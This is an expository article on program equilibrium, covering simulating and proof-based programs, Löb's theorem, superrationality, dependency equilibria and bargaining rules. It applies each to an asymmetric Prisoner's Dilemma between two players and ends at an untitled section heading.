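Programs can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating just one of the other players, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives everyone 1 point, including themselves, or keeps 2 points. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the action of the player it simulates. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting hurts everyone else equally.

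In another of their games, player 1 can punish only by transferring 3 points from player 2 to player 3, or from player 3 to player 2. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may be cheating or may be punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

### A simulated history

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program first decide how many rounds to simulate. The program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count is T.

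1. If T = 0, the program makes its opening move without simulating anything.
2. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, as they would act at each of the T earlier steps. It places a simulated program at an earlier step by removing numbers from the beginning of the sequence.
3. It then chooses an action based on the whole simulated history.

Every simulation takes place at an earlier step than the program that started it, so the process ends with probability 1. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. The same simulations occur many times, and if ε is small, repeating them would make the expected running time infinite. Storing each result the first time it is computed keeps the expected running time finite.

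If all the programs receive the same random sequence and ε is small enough, any number of players can sustain any payoffs they could reach with a shared coin, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others can hold them to. Simulation therefore achieves nearly all the outcomes in the folk theorem without comparing source code.

Each program also has private random numbers, which a player could use to defect unpredictably, as Bob wants to. To prevent this, the construction returns a special symbol whenever a simulated program reads its private numbers, and the other programs can treat that symbol as a defection.

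Even with a shared sequence, Bob can gain by defecting if Ann's program still plays tit for tat. He can defect at odd steps and cooperate at even steps. Ann's program cooperates at the first step and then copies his previous action, so the two players take turns exploiting each other. For small ε, Bob gets about 2.5, more than the 2 he gets from mutual cooperation.

Ann needs to use the longer history. Suppose both programs cooperate until they see a simulated defection or the special symbol, and defect from then on, a strategy called a *grim trigger*. If Bob defects from the first step, he gets 5 when T = 0, which has probability ε, and at most 1 otherwise. His expected payoff is at most 1 + 4ε, so he has no reason to defect if ε is at most ¼. Ann has even less reason to defect, so (4, 2) is an equilibrium.

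The players could create the shared sequence themselves with a jointly controlled lottery, in which each player writes a random string into their program and the programs generate the sequence from the combined strings. But a finite string gives a finite number of possible sequences, so there is a last possible step. A program that detected it was at that step could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit if the strings are long, but leave the details to future work.

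### Private randomness

Without a shared sequence, even a long memory doesn't protect Ann. Cooper and colleagues describe a deviation that uses the random number right after the one that ends the count. Bob's program defects if this number is below some threshold. When Ann's program simulates his, it removes numbers only from the beginning of her own sequence, so the number that decides Bob's action is the same in every simulation. She sees Bob either defect at every step or cooperate at every step, and further steps give her no new evidence. His real action depends on his own sequence, so it is independent of what she saw.

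If Bob defects with probability d, Ann therefore detects it with probability at most d, so he can again get 2.125, as with epsilon-grounded FairBot. A general result of Cooper and colleagues implies that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs of this kind cannot achieve mutual cooperation if S + T is greater than 2R for either player.

They also describe which other payoffs are possible. Roughly, an outcome can be an equilibrium if no player gains by shifting a share of their strategy to something else when the others respond by shifting the same share of theirs to a punishment. This must hold for a share of any size. The full folk theorem fails under this condition, but a version of it holds for games with *additively separable* payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 is one such game.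 In any such Prisoner's Dilemma, S + T equals R + P, which is less than 2R. Ann's payoffs have this form, but Bob's do not.

For Ann and Bob, the condition removes part of the Pareto frontier. Suppose Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates with probability b. The arrangement can be an equilibrium if b is between ¼ and ⅘, but not if it is above ⅘:

| Bob's probability of cooperating | Ann | Bob | Equilibrium with private randomness? |
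|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 3.5 | yes |
| 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | yes |
| 9/10 | 3.6 | 2.3 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | no |

Arrangements in which Bob always cooperates and Ann sometimes defects are also impossible. Bob must get at least about 2.6, or he has too little to lose from being caught. The frontier hasn't changed, but with these programs the asymmetry determines which parts of it are stable.

Because Ann's program sees several simulated steps, it can check an arrangement in which Bob defects some of the time. Bob's program can follow a fixed pattern of cooperating and defecting across the steps, with the right frequency of each, and Ann's can punish any departure from it. Oesterheld's original program sees only one action, so it can't make this check.

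### Checking twice

A program that simulates its opponent more than once can do better. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which player 1 starts with $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends the money, it doubles, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4.

Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2 returns $4 with probability p, player 2's expected payoff is p(6 − 4p), which is highest at p = ¾, where it is $2.25. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2's expected payoff is p²(6 − 4p), which is highest at p = 1, where it is $2. Player 2's best reply is then to always return $4, so the two-simulation program forms an equilibrium with a program that always returns $4 without simulating anything.

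Even programs that can simulate as often as they like can't achieve the full folk theorem without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove this with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The others can punish a defector by both hiring a lawyer, which gives everyone 9.

The proof assigns each simulating program a time step equal to the depth of its simulations, and shows that a program can detect only deviations at earlier steps than its own. Suppose pirate 1 defects from the latest step that it reaches or passes at least ¾ of the time. To deter this, pirate 2 must be at a later step at least ¾ of the time. Pirate 2 could then defect at those later steps, so pirate 1 must be at a still later step at least ¾ of the time. This contradicts the choice of the original step as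 the latest that pirate 1 reaches or passes that often, so full cooperation can't be an equilibrium.

For two players, this argument leaves more room. It doesn't exclude outcomes where each player gets strictly more than the other can hold them to and no combination of small deviations would benefit both. Cooper and colleagues leave open whether simulating programs can always sustain such outcomes. Mutual cooperation between Ann and Bob is one of them, and in their case a simple pair of programs is enough:

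- Ann's program runs Bob's twice, with independent random numbers, and cooperates only if both runs cooperate.
- Bob's program cooperates outright with probability 0.6. Otherwise it runs Ann's program once and copies its action.

Each run of Ann's program starts two runs of Bob's, and each of those starts another run of Ann's with probability 0.4. Each run of Ann's program therefore leads to an average of 0.8 runs of Ann's in the next round, so the simulations eventually stop. Starting with Ann's program takes an average of 15 runs of the two programs combined, including the first, and starting with Bob's takes 7. Every chain of simulations ends with Bob's program cooperating, so all the runs cooperate and the players get (4, 2).

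If Bob submits a program that cooperates with probability q, Ann's cooperates with probability q² instead of q. His expected payoff changes as follows:

| Bob's probability of cooperating | Ann checks once | Ann checks twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3/4 | 2.125 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Full cooperation is now the best choice for both Bob and Ann. If Ann cooperates with probability q, her expected payoff is 3.4 + 0.6q, which is highest when q = 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium, and it requires no proofs or shared randomness.

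Ann must check Bob more often than he must check her. If Bob defects with a small probability d, he gains about 3d, while each check by Ann lowers his payoff by about 2d, so she must check him at least 1.5 times on average. If Ann defects with probability d, she gains about d, while each check by Bob lowers her payoff by about 4d, so he needs to check her only a quarter of the time. Epsilon-grounded FairBot makes less than one check on average, which is enough to deter Ann but not Bob.

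The players have to know who takes which role. If both submitted Ann's program, each run would start two more runs, so neither program would ever return an action.

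## Agents that derive their action from their payoffs

Every cooperative program so far has its goal written into it. An agent that only maximises its own payoff has no such instruction, but if it can read both programs and the rules of the game, it might still work out that cooperating gives it a higher payoff.

### Choosing an action by proving what follows from it

Slepnev described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent is a program, and so is its world, which runs the agent and returns a payoff. The agent has the full code of both and works as follows:

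1. Go through all proofs up to a fixed length, and collect those that end in a statement of the form "if the agent returns action a, the world returns payoff u".
2. Return the action with the highest u.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment with two boxes. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent's code. The world therefore runs the agent twice, once to determine whether the second box is filled and once to determine which boxes the agent takes, and both runs give the same answer. Short proofs from the world's code show that the agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes only the second box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes only the second.

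*Controlling Constant Programs* points out that the world program has no input that the agent could set. Its output is a fixed number, which the agent controls only in the sense that the number depends logically on what the agent returns.

The agent is deterministic too, so only one of its actions is logically possible. Any statement about what would follow from another action has a false premise. Soares and Fallenstein call such statements *counterpossibles*. As with DIMCID, a conditional with a false premise counts as true, so if the agent in fact takes only one box, "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion dollars" is true.

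The agent doesn't act on nonsense of this kind, because it picks the highest payoff it can find. Suppose it could prove that it won't take both boxes. It could then prove that taking both pays any amount, including more than $1,000,000, so it would take both. But then it would have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound proof system. So the agent never finds such a proof, as long as the length limit leaves room for the extra steps. The only payoffs it finds are the ones that follow from the world's code.

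The length limit is arbitrary, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) removes it. The new agent uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a search for a proof will ever succeed. The agent first "plays chicken", which means that if the proof system proves it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. A sound system therefore never proves that the agent won't take an action, and the agent can safely compare the payoffs it finds. Nobody could build this agent, but it is optimal in the sense that if its proof system proves one action is best, it takes that action.

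### Two copies in the symmetric game

Suppose two copies of this agent play the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each copy sees the same game from its own seat, so both run the same code on the same input. The proof system can therefore prove that their outputs are equal, which leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection:

- If the agent cooperates, its copy does too, and it gets 3.
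- If the agent defects, its copy does too, and it gets 1.

Both copies of the agent cooperate, although its code doesn't specify cooperation. The agent defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot because it proves that defecting yields more than cooperating, 4 rather than 3 against CooperateBot and 1 rather than 0 against DefectBot. PrudentBot, by contrast, needs a separate check to tell CooperateBot from FairBot.

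The two programs don't need to have the same text, as long as the proof system can prove that they return the same action. But a small difference between them can make such a proof impossible. Suppose two oracle agents are alike except that one considers cooperation first when it plays chicken and the other considers defection first. If the proof system were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so each agent would take the first action on its list, and the actions would differ. The system can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the two agents act alike.

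In *What about the prisoner's dilemma?*, a reader proposed a match between the oracle agent and a program that cooperates if and only if both players make the same move. Slepnev took this to mean a program that cooperates if the proof system proves that the two actions are equal. He expected the opponent to defect and his own agent to break down because it could not find a payoff for every action. As with PrudentBot's second check, the proof system can't prove that the opponent's search fails, so the agent can't prove that the opponent defects.

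### Where the argument fails for Ann and Bob

Ann's and Bob's agents start from different payoffs, so nothing guarantees that their outputs are equal.

Ann's agent can still prove that she gets 4 if both players cooperate, but it lacks the statement "if Ann's agent cooperates, so does Bob's", which followed from the equality of outputs in the symmetric game. Without it, cooperating could give Ann either 4 or 0, and defecting either 5 or 1, so her agent has no evident way to prove a definite payoff for either action. Slepnev suggested that an agent without any proofs might return a random action. If the agent looks for guaranteed minimums instead, it can prove that Ann gets at least 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by defecting. It then defects, Bob's agent does the same, and each player gets 1.

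In the discussion of his 2010 post, Slepnev wrote that if the payoffs are even slightly asymmetric, "the agents are back to square one". If one player's payoff for mutual cooperation fell from 3 to 2.99, the two agents would no longer be doing the same computation. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* likewise wrote that "we have no foothold at all" when the players have different payoffs.

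Slepnev also had a more general reason to doubt that a program could maximise its own payoff and play well against itself in every game. People could settle any bargaining dispute by running two copies of such a program with the parties' payoffs and reading off the result. From the literature on bargaining, he thought it very unlikely that there is a universal way to settle such disputes, and so thought the program equally unlikely.

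This argument isn't conclusive. A program might reach a definite outcome in every game because of arbitrary details in its code, and nobody would have to accept that outcome as fair. But if a program chose the outcome for Ann and Bob on some principle, that principle would amount to a bargaining rule, even if its designer hadn't thought of it as one.

### An attempted repair

One reader thought that Löb's theorem could supply the missing link between the two agents. Let E be the statement "Ann's agent cooperates if and only if Bob's does". Applied to Ann and Bob, the argument runs:

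1. Suppose E has a short proof. Ann's agent can then prove that cooperating gives her 4 and defecting gives her 1, and Bob's can prove that cooperating gives him 2 and defecting gives him 1.
2. Both agents therefore cooperate, which makes E true.
3. So if E is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, E is provable, and both agents cooperate.

Slepnev found the mistake in step 2. Löb's theorem applies only if the proof system can carry out this reasoning itself. But Ann's agent cooperates only if it doesn't also find a proof that defecting gives her, say, 42. No such proof exists if the system is consistent, but the system can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule the proof out. FairBot avoids this difficulty because it needs only one proof to cooperate, while a maximiser's action also depends on which proofs don't exist.

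A program discussed next fits the theorem better. It defects by default, but cooperates if it can prove that cooperating yields one payoff and defecting yields a lower one. If E is provable, Ann's and Bob's programs both find the proofs required for cooperation, whatever else they might prove. The proof system can verify this, so Löb's theorem applies and the players get (4, 2).

Slepnev objected that this program doesn't maximise anything, because it treats the two actions differently. A proof that cooperating is better makes it cooperate, but a proof that defecting is better has no effect. The reader replied that a consistent system can't prove both, so the program would still defect against CooperateBot, and Slepnev accepted this.

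However, the reply does not account for conditionals with false premises. The following argument, which does not come from a published source, assumes that Ann's program searches for proofs in PA without a length limit and considers only the game's four payoffs. Suppose its opponent is CooperateBot.

1. PA proves that if Ann's program cooperates, she gets 4.
2. Suppose PA also proves that her program cooperates. It then proves "if Ann's program defects, she gets 0", because the premise is false.
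3. Her program now has proofs of 4 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it cooperates.
4. The statement "Ann's program cooperates" is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

Ann's program cooperates with CooperateBot, so she gets 4 instead of 5. PA also proves that she would get 5 by defecting. This doesn't contradict the proof that she would get 0 by defecting, because she doesn't defect.

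By the same reasoning, the program cooperates against any opponent exactly when PA proves that its cooperation implies the opponent's. CIMCIC follows the same rule, so the two programs behave identically even though this one compares payoffs.

Slepnev described this danger in his 2011 post. An agent can act on a silly conditional and thereby make its premise false, which makes the conditional true. His original agent avoids this because it examines all the proofs within its limit and takes the highest payoff. But for the same reason, the proof system can't be used to predict what the agent will do, and the repair by Löb's theorem would have required that prediction.

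### Programs with a default action

The same reader later gave up on the repaired program because of its default action. Two such programs can both abandon their defaults, as Ann's and Bob's do when they cooperate. But the reader could not prove that one would ever abandon its default while the other kept to it, even when that outcome was best for both.

An invented game shows what can go wrong:

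| | Bob stays | Bob moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Ann moves** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each program stays unless it can prove that moving is better. Ann does better by staying whatever Bob does, so Bob should move, which would give each player 3. But Bob's program moves only if it can prove that moving gives him 3, which requires proving that Ann's program stays. Ann's program stays because its search for a proof that moving is better fails, and PA again can't prove that the search fails. Bob's program therefore stays, and each player gets 1, although their interests coincide completely.

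If moving were Bob's default instead, each player would get 3. But to choose the right defaults, the designer must already know which outcome to aim for. In games with more than two actions, the designer must single out a combination of actions. Slepnev thought the obvious way was to take any accepted method of finding a fair outcome, use Löb's theorem to reach it, and otherwise play safe. He complained that this only carried an old idea over from source-code comparison to proofs, and wrote that "fairness and enforcement are orthogonal issues."

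### Superrationality without symmetry

A similar but older argument to the one from copies doesn't involve programs. In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, Douglas Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone determines what to do, everyone who reasons correctly about the same situation must reach the same answer. The players in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma will therefore either all cooperate or all defect. Since they can foresee this, they cooperate. Hofstadter called this *superrationality*.

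Ann and Bob aren't in the same situation, so the argument doesn't apply to them. They could still compare the two outcomes in which their actions have the same name, but the names are arbitrary. Swapping the names of Bob's two actions would make the matching outcomes the ones in which one player exploits the other.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extended superrationality to asymmetric games by replacing symmetry with two assumptions. The players are rational in every possible world, and they correctly predict each other in every possible world. If Ann had acted differently, Bob would have foreseen it and would still have responded rationally. The solution comes from repeated elimination:

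1. For each action a player could take, find the player's lowest payoff among the outcomes that remain. Ignore actions with no remaining outcomes.
2. The highest of these is the payoff the player can guarantee.
3. Remove every outcome that gives some player less than this guarantee.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

If an outcome survives, it is the only one, and Fourny calls it the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. The method requires that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, which is true of Ann and Bob. This is how it runs on their game:

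| Round | Ann can guarantee | Bob can guarantee | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, by defecting | 1, by defecting | (0, 5) and (5, 0) | (4, 2) and (1, 1) |
| 2 | 4, by cooperating | 2, by cooperating | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |

The second round depends on what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Suppose Ann expects (1, 1) and defects. If she had cooperated, the outcome could not have been (0, 5), because she would have foreseen it and preferred to defect. It would therefore have been (4, 2), which is better for her than (1, 1), so defecting was irrational.

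The method reaches mutual cooperation but barely deals with the asymmetry, because it uses only the order in which each player ranks the outcomes. Ann and Bob both rank them T > R > P > S, as in the symmetric game, so the size of Bob's gain from mutual cooperation makes no difference.

It also considers only fixed actions, whereas programs can randomise with probabilities that the opponent can read. To test whether this matters, suppose Bob has a third action, which is to cooperate with probability 5/7. The calculations here are not from a published source:

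| | Bob cooperates | Bob cooperates with probability 5/7 | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4, 2 | 2.86, 2.86 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 3.86, 0.29 | 1, 1 |

The first round again removes every outcome that gives either player less than 1, leaving (4, 2), (2.86, 2.86) and (1, 1). Bob can now guarantee 2.86 with his new action, so the second round removes (4, 2) as well as (1, 1), and the players end up with 2.86 each. If Ann also gets a new action, to cooperate with probability 3/5, the elimination leads back to (4, 2). The result therefore depends on which probabilities the table includes.

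In some games, this process eliminates every outcome. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 0 if both go straight and 2 if both swerve. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. The first round eliminates the crash. Going straight then appears to guarantee each driver 3, and since no outcome gives 3 to both, the second round eliminates all the remaining outcomes. Fourny tested about 12 million games with three actions per player and found an equilibrium in about 9 million of them.

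The battle of the sexes has no such equilibrium either. Ann and Bob play this game when they choose between a program that aims for (4, 2) and one that aims for 20/7 each, so the method gives no answer for that choice.

The assumption of perfect prediction is also stronger than what readable code provides. Programs can read the code that was submitted, but this doesn't determine which program Bob would have submitted if Ann had submitted a different one. Fourny makes the same comparison with program equilibrium and leaves open how to design a program game that matches the assumption. In Fourny's view, players would reach the same outcome if they merely believed they could predict each other perfectly. But if only Ann believes this and Bob defects, she gets 0.

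### Cooperation supported by beliefs

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a weaker requirement, the *dependency equilibrium*, for which players only need suitable beliefs about how their actions are correlated. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies it to agents in distant parts of the universe who can't affect or observe each other. Each agent can still treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose.

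A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all the players' actions in which every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff for that player, given what the action indicates about the other players' actions. If the players' actions are independent, it is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose Ann and Bob both believe that they will take the same action, cooperating with probability 0.99 and defecting with probability 0.01. Ann then expects a payoff of 4 given that she cooperates and 1 given that she defects. For Bob, these payoffs are 2 and 1. Cooperating is better for both, but they still assign some probability to defecting. The definition therefore lets that probability go to zero, and in the limit mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

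Any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. Spohn proved a folk theorem of this kind, and Treutlein generalised it. Treutlein's version allows a continuous range of actions, so "cooperate with probability ¾" can count as a single action.

If Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates with probability ¾, their expected payoffs are (3, 2.75). This arrangement is a dependency equilibrium if each player believes that the other will keep to it if they do, and will otherwise defect. Ann then expects 3 and Bob 2.75 from keeping to it, and each expects at most 1 from deviating. The same construction works for every other arrangement that gives both players more than 1, including the one that gives them 20/7 each. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, if each player believes that the other will defect in any case.

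The construction resembles the proof of the folk theorem for programs, except that the punishment exists only in the players' beliefs, whereas in that proof the opponent's code carries it out. The definition does not specify where those beliefs come from. Treutlein therefore treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem and argues that the players might converge on the Nash bargaining solution.

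Similarity between the players could justify such a belief, but only for some statements. If Ann and Bob reason alike, Ann's decision to insist on her favourite outcome is evidence that Bob will insist on his. Treutlein reports a similar argument that when people promote their own values, this is evidence that others with different values are doing the same, and the efforts may cancel out.

If Ann and Bob insist on different outcomes, each gets 1, so similarity gives both of them a reason to compromise, but it doesn't determine which compromise they should choose. Ann might regard (4, 2) as a reasonable concession because she could have asked for (4.5, 1), while Bob might regard (3, 2.75) as one because he could have asked for (1, 4.25). Their programs can therefore fail to agree even if Ann and Bob each correctly predict that the other will make a concession.

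## Rules for choosing one outcome when the players disagree

Ann and Bob could settle on one compromise by using a *bargaining rule*. The rule takes the payoffs they can reach and the *disagreement point*, which is what they get without an agreement, and returns a point on the Pareto frontier. A program with such a rule can calculate a target for any game, so its programmer doesn't have to write one in by hand.

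For Ann and Bob, the disagreement point is mutual defection, (1, 1). In some games a player can improve the final bargain by threatening something else, but not in this one. If Bob threatens to defect and Ann says she would cooperate, the disagreement point becomes (0, 5). That point is already on the frontier, so there is nothing left to bargain over and Ann gets 0. The same happens to Bob if he says he would cooperate and Ann threatens to defect.

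### Four rules and four outcomes

The calculations for Ann and Bob from here on are not from a published source. Each of the four rules below picks an outcome in which Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates with some probability b. Ann then gets 4b and Bob gets 5 − 3b, so compared with mutual defection she gains 4b − 1 and he gains 4 − 3b.

- The *utilitarian* rule picks the largest sum of payoffs. The sum is 5 + b, which is largest at b = 1, so the outcome is (4, 2). If Ann sometimes defected instead, the sum would fall below 6.
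- The *Nash* rule picks the largest product of gains. The product is (4b − 1)(4 − 3b) = 19b − 12b² − 4, which is largest at b = 19/24. Bob defects 5 times in 24, and the payoffs are (19/6, 21/8). The product is about 3.52, compared with 3 at mutual cooperation.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule gives each player the same fraction of the most they could gain. Ann's best individually rational payoff is 4.5, a gain of 3.5, and Bob's is 4.25, a gain of 3.25. Their gains must therefore be in the ratio 14 to 13, which happens at b = 69/94.
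- The *egalitarian* rule gives both players the same gain. Setting 4b − 1 = 4 − 3b gives b = 5/7, and each player gets 20/7.

| Rule | Bob defects | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | never | 4 | 2 |
| Nash product | 21% of the time | 3.17 | 2.63 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 27% of the time | 2.94 | 2.80 |
| Equal gains | 29% of the time | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Ann prefers the rules in the order of the table, and Bob prefers them in the reverse order.

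The rules narrow the dispute. Ann could get anything from 1 to 4.5 on the individually rational part of the frontier, but the rules only give her between 2.86 and 4. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) give a starker example with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are on the frontier, but no impartial rule would choose the second. According to the paper, the difficulty is specific to asymmetric games, because in a symmetric game a fair coin toss between the players' favourite outcomes can satisfy every impartial rule at once.

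The choice of rule can also affect which programs will work. Programs that simulate each other without shared randomness or repeated checks can sustain these arrangements only if Bob cooperates at most 80% of the time. Under the Nash rule he cooperates 79% of the time, just within the limit, but under the largest-sum rule he exceeds it.

### The axioms behind the rules

John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), approached bargaining through a few general assumptions, or axioms, about what a solution should be like. Later authors proposed others, and five are enough to compare the four rules:

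- *Pareto optimality*: the chosen outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- *Impartiality*: relabelling the players doesn't change what each of them gets.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the units or the zero point of one player's payoffs doesn't change the outcome.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing outcomes that the rule did not choose doesn't change its choice.
- *Monotonicity*: if the payoffs for some outcome rise, neither player ends up worse off.

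All four rules satisfy the first two axioms in Ann and Bob's game. They differ on the others:

| | Largest sum | Nash product | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Independence | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Monotonicity | no | no | in a weaker form | yes |

The Nash rule is the only one that satisfies the first four axioms whenever the set of reachable payoffs is convex, meaning that it contains every average of two of its points. Ann and Bob's set is convex. The proof for their game is short:

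1. Choose new units in which the Nash outcome is a gain of 1 for each player. Ann's unit is 13/6 of her old points and Bob's is 13/8. By scale invariance, this doesn't affect the choice.
2. In the new units, the two gains add up to 2 wherever Ann always cooperates and Bob sometimes defects. All the other outcomes that both players would accept lie below that line.
3. Imagine that the players could reach every pair of gains on or below the line. This larger problem is symmetric, so impartiality and Pareto optimality require a gain of 1 each.
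4. The real problem has fewer outcomes but still includes this one. By independence, the choice stays the same.

Critics of the Nash rule reject the last step. The imagined problem includes outcomes that give Ann up to 5.33, but in the actual problem she can't get more than 4.5 unless Bob gets less than 1. Under independence, this lower maximum doesn't change the chosen outcome.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's independence axiom with a form of monotonicity and showed that the resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution. An invented example shows why someone might prefer their rule. Two players get nothing if they disagree, and can reach (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5), (10, 0) and any mixture of these. Both rules pick (7.5, 7.5). Then (10, 7) and its mixtures with the other outcomes become possible too. Whatever player 1 gets,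 player 2 could now get at least as much as before, but the Nash rule moves to (10, 7) and player 2 loses half a point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both players about 7.69, so both benefit.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule doesn't satisfy monotonicity in the strong form given above, although Stastny and colleagues list it as doing so. If Bob's payoff for exploiting Ann rises from 5 to 6, Ann's payoff under the rule falls from 2.94 to 2.87, because Bob's best possible payoff has gone up. The rule does satisfy a weaker version, in which a player can't lose from new outcomes if the other player's best payoff stays the same. Raising Bob's payoff for exploiting Ann to 6 also lowers Ann's payoff under the Nash rule, from 3.17 to 3, but under equal gains it raises both players' payoffs to 3.

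The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also depends on outcomes that nobody expects to happen. Suppose the rule chooses (2.94, 2.80), and then a law forbids every outcome that gives Ann more than 4. The rule now chooses (2.77, 2.92), even though (2.94, 2.80) is still allowed. The result also depends on how a player's best payoff is defined. Treutlein defines it as the player's highest reachable payoff, even if reaching it leaves the other player worse off than disagreement would. Ann's and Bob's best payoffs are then both 5, and the rule gives the same result as equal gains.

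Treutlein prefers the Nash rule and rejects the idea that a player deserves more because their best possible outcome is better. He prefers the Nash rule partly because models of how people bargain also lead to it. In the best-known model, two players take turns making offers, and after each refusal the talks have a small chance of breaking down. As that chance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash outcome. But this is only indirect support for using the rule in a program game, where each player submits one program and nobody makes a counteroffer.

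*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the experimental evidence on which rules people favour as inconclusive, so people's preferences don't settle the choice of rule either.

### Whose units?

Critics object that the largest-sum and equal-gains rules both compare one player's points with the other's. Doubling all of Bob's payoffs doesn't change his preferences, but the sum becomes 4b + 2(5 − 3b) = 10 − 2b, which grows as Bob cooperates less. The largest-sum rule then picks the individually rational outcome that is worst for Ann, where she gets 1 and Bob gets 4.25 in his original units. Without the requirement of individual rationality, she would get 0.

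Mutual cooperation has the largest sum only if the factor applied to Bob's payoffs is between 1/2 and 4/3. At exactly 4/3, every outcome between (0, 5) and (4, 2) has the same sum. Below 1/2, the rule picks (4.5, 1).

Doubling Bob's payoffs has the opposite effect under the equal-gains rule. The rule then requires 4b − 1 = 2(4 − 3b), so b = 0.9. Ann gets 3.6 and Bob gets 2.3 in his old units, compared with 2.86 each before. Bob therefore has an incentive to scale up the payoffs he reports to a program that maximises the sum, and to scale them down for one that equalises gains. He has no incentive to do either under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules.

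A standard scale could prevent this kind of manipulation. For example, the players could set each player's worst payoff to 0 and best to 5, as Ann's and Bob's already are, or divide each player's payoffs by their standard deviation over the four cells of the table. The largest sum is still at (4, 2). But Treutlein shows that scaling by variance can leave a player worse off than having no agreement. In his example, both players get 0 by default, and one option would take a point from player 1 and give player 2 three points. Their payoffs have the same variance, so scaling doesn't change which option has the largest sum. The rule picks that option, and player 1 would have no reason to take part.

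Treutlein also argues that giving the players equal gains makes sense only when they have a common currency, such as money that each values in the same way.

### Asymmetry that makes no difference

Suppose the payoffs for mutual cooperation are (4, 3) instead of (4, 2), with the other payoffs unchanged. The game is still asymmetric, but the Nash rule now picks mutual cooperation, as does the rule of choosing the largest sum.

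A small change to the outcome increases the Nash product if it raises one player's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. At (4, 2), Ann's gain is 3 and Bob's is 1. If Ann gives up 0.01 points, Bob receives 0.0075, so her gain falls by about 0.33%, his rises by 0.75%, and the product goes up. At (4, 3), Bob's gain is 2, and he receives only half a point for each point Ann gives up. If she gives up 0.01 points there, her gain still falls by about 0.33% but his rises by only 0.25%, so the product goes down. With Ann's payoffs fixed, the Nash rule selects mutual cooperation whenever it gives Bob at least 19/7, or about 2.71.

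Under equal gains, even small differences between the players change the outcome. In the same game, Bob defects one time in six, which gives each player 10/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives about (3.41, 3.30). Two programs that use different rules can therefore disagree about a mildly asymmetric game, even if one of them would treat it just like a symmetric one.

### Why a rule in the code is not enough

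If Ann's and Bob's programs contain the same rule and use the same payoffs, they calculate the same target. They can then reach it by any method that works for a fixed target, such as proof search. Agreeing on a rule is easier than agreeing on a separate target for every game.

But if Ann's program accepts only the largest sum and Bob's accepts only equal gains, both defect, as proof-based programs with different fixed targets do. Each player would still prefer to choose the rule. If Bob will accept whatever rule he finds in Ann's program, she should submit the largest-sum rule, and in the reverse case he should submit the equal-gains rule.

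If the players disagree about which rule to use, they could try to adopt a rule for choosing rules, but they would have the same disagreement about that. They can use axioms to argue for a particular rule, but axioms don't make it unprofitable to submit a program with a different rule, because how much a player loses by deviating depends on the other player's program.

### Accepting an unfair demand only some of the time

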